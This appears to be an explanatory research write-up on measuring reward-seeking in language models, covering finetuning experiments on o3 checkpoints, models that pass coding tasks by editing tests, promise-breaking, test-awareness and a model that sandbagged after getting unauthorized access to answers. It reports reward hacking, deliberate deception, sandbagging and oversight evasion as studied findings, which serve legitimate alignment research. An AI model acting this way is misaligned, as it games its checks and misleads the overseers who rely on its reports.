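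The test for a comparative goal is still whether an agent would give up reward to lower its reference point by more. Suppose that before choosing between A and B, an agent can give up 0.10 to replace B with D. If it does so and then picks A, it gets 0.90 instead of 1.00, but the average payoff of the pair drops from 0.875 to 0.50. Its margin over the average rises from 0.125 to 0.40, so an agent with a comparative goal would make this trade. The agent with one logit per option has learned nothing that would lead it to do so, even though it picks C over B. Participants in the experiments above could choose only among the options they were given, so their choices can't show whether anyone would have given up reward to make the alternatives worse.

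## Reward-seeking measured during the training of OpenAI o3

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) compared copies of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 saved at four points in its reinforcement learning, whereas the language models' weights never changed in the transfer experiments. The later copies, or checkpoints, sided more often with whatever they believed their grader rewards. Most of the researchers work at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and the rest work at OpenAI.

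### Changing a model's beliefs about its grader

Højmark and colleagues measure the degree of reward-seeking by how much a model's behavior depends on its beliefs about the grader. Earning high reward does not by itself count as reward-seeking, so they exclude a boat-racing agent that learned to circle forever and collect points but had no concept of a grader.

When the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that tries to please the grader acts just like one that tries to do what the developers want. The researchers therefore change what the model believes about the grader and check whether its behavior changes.

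Højmark and colleagues teach the model the grader's preferences through synthetic document finetuning, which means further training on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts written as if some claim were true. Stating the preferences in the prompt would be easier, but they are false and often silly, and a capable model might disbelieve them or take the prompt for a test. The documents describe what the grader rewards but never how AI models respond, so the model has no described behavior to copy.

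One measurement has five steps:

1. Choose two ways of writing code that work equally well. In Python, for instance, a programmer can build a list in a single expression, called a comprehension, or with a for-loop.
2. Generate about 4,600 documents in which OpenAI's grader prefers comprehensions and as many in which users prefer loops. Finetune one copy of the model on both sets.
3. Finetune a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
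4. Give both copies the same programming tasks, without mentioning anyone's preferences, and count how often each writes comprehensions.
5. Subtract the second copy's rate from the first copy's.

The gap is positive if the model follows the grader, negative if it follows users, and zero if its use of comprehensions doesn't depend on what anyone wants.

The second party matters because models infer one party's wishes from another's. In early trials, the documents described only one party. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned of an invented EU regulation that required comprehensions, reasoned that the leadership would want to comply, and wrote comprehensions. The effect was about the same size whichever party the documents described, so it didn't show whom the model was trying to please.

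Højmark and colleagues set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and the invented EU law. They included the law as a control because it should matter least to a coding model. They repeated the measurement for the choice between single and double quotation marks and for two styles of error handling. To average across tasks, they converted each rate p to log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), because a rate near 0% or 100% has little room to move.

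### Models with known targets

To check the method, the researchers finetuned OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b into three versions that tried to please either the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The training examples showed the model acting on that party's wishes and reasoning as if pleasing it were its own goal. On short Python problems, the method identified the right party for all three versions. For example, the version trained to please the grader had a gap of 81 percentage points in the grader's favor when users wanted the opposite.

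Across four sets of coding tasks, only the version trained to please users failed to show the expected gap. Its average gap leaned slightly toward the grader on three of the sets. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to how that version was trained, since gpt-oss-120b already favored the grader and the version's gaps did move toward users on every set. Their explanation is plausible, but the failure means a gap's sign is less reliable than a change in the gap between two versions of the same model.

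A more independent check used two models that Redwood Research had trained with reinforcement learning on coding tasks. Both had learned to pass by editing the tests. Averaged over the three opponents, the gap for comprehensions on short Python problems rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in its reward-hacking version. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 points to 15. Redwood Research had separately formed the impression that the Kimi model learned to reward hack less strongly.

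The documents never mentioned the exploits these models had learned, so a narrow habit of editing tests wouldn't by itself explain why the models changed how they build lists. The figures of 33 and 86 apply only to that feature and that set of tasks, although the reward hackers generally had larger gaps elsewhere too.

### The growing gap in o3

The four o3 checkpoints come from a period of capabilities-focused reinforcement learning, before any safety training. Højmark and colleagues finetuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three features, six pairings of the four parties and two directions. They tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks. Ten of these involved an ethically loaded situation, such as writing a compliance report for an airline whose sensor readings do not comply with the law, but the researchers scored only the style of the code.

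Averaged over the 14 sets, the gap in the grader's favor grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest against all three opponents. The estimated probability of growth was 1.000 for each. Pairings without the grader changed much less, although the gap between users and EU law probably grew a little too. The grader's gap grew against every opponent on the short Python problems and the promise-keeping task described below, but the evidence of growth was weak on ordinary multi-step coding exercises. On a set built around ethical dilemmas, the gap between the grader and users probably shrank.

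The later checkpoints also recalled the documents more often while reasoning. Among the longest fifth of reasoning traces on the ten ethically loaded sets, the share that mentioned the documents' claims rose from about 1% to 11%. The growing gap might therefore reflect better recall rather than a stronger wish to please the grader. To test this, the researchers kept only the attempts whose reasoning recalled a preference correctly, and the gap still grew. But this filter discarded almost all of the earliest checkpoint's attempts on the added tasks, so the control is weaker evidence than the main result.

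Højmark and colleagues also raise an explanation they haven't tested. As a model becomes a better programmer, it might simply associate code more closely with graders than with users or executives. They suggest testing this by setting the grader against Python's official style guide, which is at least as closely tied to code as the grader is.

### Keeping or breaking a promise

Coding style is harmless, so the researchers also instilled beliefs about honesty. In one version of the documents, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other version swaps these preferences. In the test, a coding agent can get the access it needs only by promising a supervisor never to use a certain editing tool, but it can't finish the task without that tool. The table shows how often each checkpoint made the promise and then broke it.

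| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

In one attempt, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, then reasoned that the grader would run unit tests, which would fail if the model kept its word. It called its plan "explicit deception" in its reasoning and went ahead. The difference between early and late checkpoints also appeared in a second test, in which the model could avoid bad consequences only by falsifying a regulatory report.

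The late checkpoint broke the promise about as often before it read any documents as it did after reading that the grader rewards completion. Most of the 78-point gap between the two late copies therefore came from the documents saying that the grader rewards honesty, which cut the rate to 9%. This would make sense if the model had already assumed that graders reward completion. Reading about honesty can't by itself explain the gap, because both copies read equally about honesty and completion, and their documents differed only in which party preferred which. It could still make any model more honest, and both sets of documents did lower the early checkpoint's rate.

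In the honest-grader condition, the late checkpoint gave up the task 91% of the time, although its developers wanted the task finished. This resembles the choice between reward and task that Turner set as a test of his position, but it doesn't meet his full standard. A model might also keep a promise for its own sake.

### When the model recognizes a test

The researchers also tried the simpler method of stating the conflicting preferences in the prompt. They confirmed that models told to favor one party above all others did so, but the method didn't reproduce the growing gap on the o3 checkpoints. The early checkpoint followed the grader more than the late one when the preferences were in the system or developer message. When they were in the user's message, the gap between grader and users rose from 56 to 69 points, while the gap between grader and leadership changed little, from 50 to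 48.

The prompt method was even less stable on GPT-5.5, a later, safety-trained OpenAI model. When the preferences appeared in the user's message, its gaps in the grader's favor were 19 and 40 points. After the researchers added one line hinting at a hidden task, the gaps fell to −9 and −5. In one attempt, the model's output described the stated preference as a possible trap to test whether it would choose grading over OpenAI.

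Højmark and colleagues conclude that the prompt method fails because later models reason more about being tested, so their answers reflect their usual dispositions less well. The late checkpoint was also worse at following instructions in general, which would shrink its gaps. The researchers prefer the finetuning method partly because it orders the checkpoints as they expected, but that agreement is not independent evidence. The reward hackers, which they did not train, provide better support for the method.

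A scan of about 80,000 attempts found only one in which a model seemed to wonder whether the planted information was a red herring, but a model could have such doubts without writing them down. The researchers expect that more capable models might notice that finetuning had changed their beliefs and hide their preferences. The o3 result also comes from one training run, mostly on short programming tasks, and models have more trouble recalling the finetuning documents in complex tasks.

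### Reasoning about graders elsewhere

The checkpoints' written reasoning provides similar evidence. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, examines the same stretch of o3's training. It defines "metagaming" as reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario a model is given. Metagaming became more common in both safety and capability tests. In one test it rose steadily while the length of the reasoning stayed roughly constant, so longer reasoning doesn't explain that rise. A narrower kind, in which the model says its alignment is being tested, rose from 2% to 20.6% of attempts on safety tests and stayed at zero on capability tests.

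Since the finetuning study covers only checkpoints without safety training, it can't show whether the released o3 was a reward-seeker. Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared the last of these checkpoints with the released model and found that the effect of the later training varied widely.

| Test | Metagaming before | Metagaming after |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| Deliberate underperformance on a quiz | 23.5% | 54.5% |
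| Falsifying a log | 54.9% | 2.7% |

Misaligned actions also fell in the log test, from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have come to act well for good reasons, or it may have stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya couldn't yet tell which. In real use, they confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of sampled internal coding conversations and about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT turns. The model didn't show awareness that it was in real use in any of these cases.

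Metagaming differs from reward-seeking because a model can think about its grader and then ignore what the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the study by Højmark and colleagues, gives an example in which thinking about the grader did determine the model's answer. A user asked a late o3 checkpoint for a random odd number, but stray text in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should output an even number and answered 4.

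Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes a related tendency in that model to reason about how a grader will score its outputs. Anthropic judged the effects on behavior modest but worth watching. Højmark and colleagues report that a monitor reading the model's internal activations detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

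Anthropic also looked for unspoken grader awareness in training transcripts of Claude Mythos Preview, released to selected organizations in April 2026. In a case that Højmark and colleagues cite, the model got unauthorized access to the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A model aiming for the highest possible score would do this only if it expected that getting caught would be worse for it than a lower score.

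### How relative credit can favor modeling the grader

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a programming problem, and hidden tests score each one pass or fail. One test uses an empty list, which the instructions don't mention. Seven attempts follow the instructions and fail. In the eighth, the model considers what the tests are likely to check, handles the empty list and passes. The group mean is 1/8, so the eighth attempt gets a credit of +7/8 and the others get −1/8. The table shows how the credits change as the model considers the tests in more of its attempts.

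| Attempts that model the grader and pass | Credit for each pass | Credit for each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | +7/8 | −1/8 |
| 4 of 8 | +1/2 | −1/2 |
| 7 of 8 | +1/8 | −7/8 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | – |

Each success gets the most credit while the disposition to model the grader is rare, but few groups then include an attempt that has it. If attempts that model the grader always pass and the others always fail, the formula for two actions gives an average push proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the share of attempts that model the grader. That product is about 0.01 when p is 1%, 0.25 when p is 50% and 0.01 again when p is 99%, so the disposition would spread slowly, then quickly, then slowly again.

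Once every attempt models the grader and passes, the credit is zero, so training stops strengthening the disposition to model the grader but doesn't weaken it. Since baselines cancel on average, the example doesn't depend on which baseline OpenAI used for o3.

The example assumes that modeling the grader helps. If the instructions had mentioned the empty list, all eight attempts might have passed, and thinking about the tests would have earned no credit. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that successful reward hacking stayed very rare in the part of o3's training they examined, so exploits were probably not the main source of any advantage. Any advantage more likely came from anticipating what a fair test would check, though they did not measure how much this helped.

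The best evidence that thinking about the grader increases reward comes from another model, Claude Fable 5. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader lowered its reward in training. If the representation helped attempts score well, attempts that used it would have had a positive advantage. But suppressing it might also have disrupted other computations the model needed, so it's unclear how much of the drop came from the model thinking less about the grader.

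### What the gap leaves open about goals

A large gap is compatible with several motives. A model might value the grader's approval for its own sake, or want approval to avoid modification and pursue some other aim later, as Mallen's schemers would. Højmark and colleagues deliberately count both as reward-seeking. In the discussion of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a researcher who had examined o3's reasoning objected to calling the model "just a reward-on-the-episode seeker" and thought the correct interpretation was "we can't tell what it is".

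Højmark and colleagues also did not test whether models aim for a high score or a score above their usual one. In one of their invented documents, solutions that use comprehensions pass 96% of the grader's code-quality checks. A model would respond by writing comprehensions whether it was trying to get the highest possible score, beat its average, or outscore other attempts. None of the tasks let a model lower the standard for comparison, so these goals all led to the same code.

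Their method could distinguish comparative from absolute goals if the documents described an action that lowers scores instead of a coding style. One copy of the model would learn that clearing a shared cache lowers an attempt's own score by one point and the score of every other attempt at the same problem by four. The second copy would learn that clearing the cache lowers the attempt's own score by one point and affects no other attempt. A model that wanted a high score would leave the cache alone in both cases, while a model that wanted to outscore the other attempts would clear it only in the first.
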